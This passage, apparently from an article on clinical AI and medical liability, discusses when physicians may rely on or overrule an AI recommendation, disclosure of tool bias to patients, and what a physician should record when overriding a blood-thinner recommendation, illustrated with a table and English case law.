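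Under this reasoning, the 71-year-old woman's physician would be in a weak position if he gave her a blood thinner only because a tool for simple cases recommended it, since her ulcer and kidney problems mean her case isn't simple. If a scan had confirmed the clot and he had checked for bleeding, he would have his own grounds for the treatment.

He may also have to tell her about the tool. Berz argues that if an AI is known to perform worse for a group the patient belongs to, the physician may have a duty to disclose the added risk of a wrong diagnosis. If nobody has tested the tool on that group, the duty is less clear. This gives hospitals an awkward incentive not to check their results by patient group, because they then have less to disclose.

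### What to record when overruling AI

Missing records can weaken a physician's or hospital's case in court. In *Keefe*, an English case about workplace noise, the employer had failed to take required measurements, so the court treated the injured worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could reason the same way about a hospital that should have kept an AI's output and didn't. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to apply that reasoning to a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

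A useful record includes what the AI recommended and why the physician disagreed. Software can capture the recommendation automatically. The table shows what the record might contain if a tool recommended a full-dose blood thinner for the woman and her physician decided to wait.

| What to record | Example | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version and time | Name and version of the tool, 14:10 | Software |
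| Information it received | Scan result, age, kidney function, ulcer last year | Software |
| Output as it appeared, with any confidence score or warning | "Start full-dose blood thinner"; no confidence score | Software |
| Decision | Not followed for now | Physician |
| Reason specific to the patient | Black stools since noon, which the tool did not have | Physician |
| Independent check | Blood count has fallen since this morning | Physician |
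| Patient's view | Fears another bleed more than another clot | Physician |
| When to reconsider | Specialist review at 18:00, or sooner if her breathing worsens | Physician |

The physician needs to write only a few lines. "Clinical judgment" would be a poor reason to record, because nobody could check it later or learn from it. He should write the note when he makes the decision, since a reason added after the patient has bled is less convincing.

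A physician should make a similar record when he follows AI advice that could cause serious harm. Berz wants the record to show how a clinician came to accept, change or reject the AI's output. If physicians document only their overrides, following the AI takes less paperwork than overriding it, and a hospital can't compare the two.

With both kinds of record, the hospital can trace what happened to the patients and tell physicians how their decisions turned out. It should also review cases in which physicians followed the AI and the patient did badly, because physicians who saw only their failed overrides would learn never to disagree. Reviewers should judge each decision by what the physician knew at the time, since a bleed can follow a reasonable decision. Fear of lawsuits may still make physicians write defensively, and a hospital that uses the notes to punish them will learn little from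 what they write.
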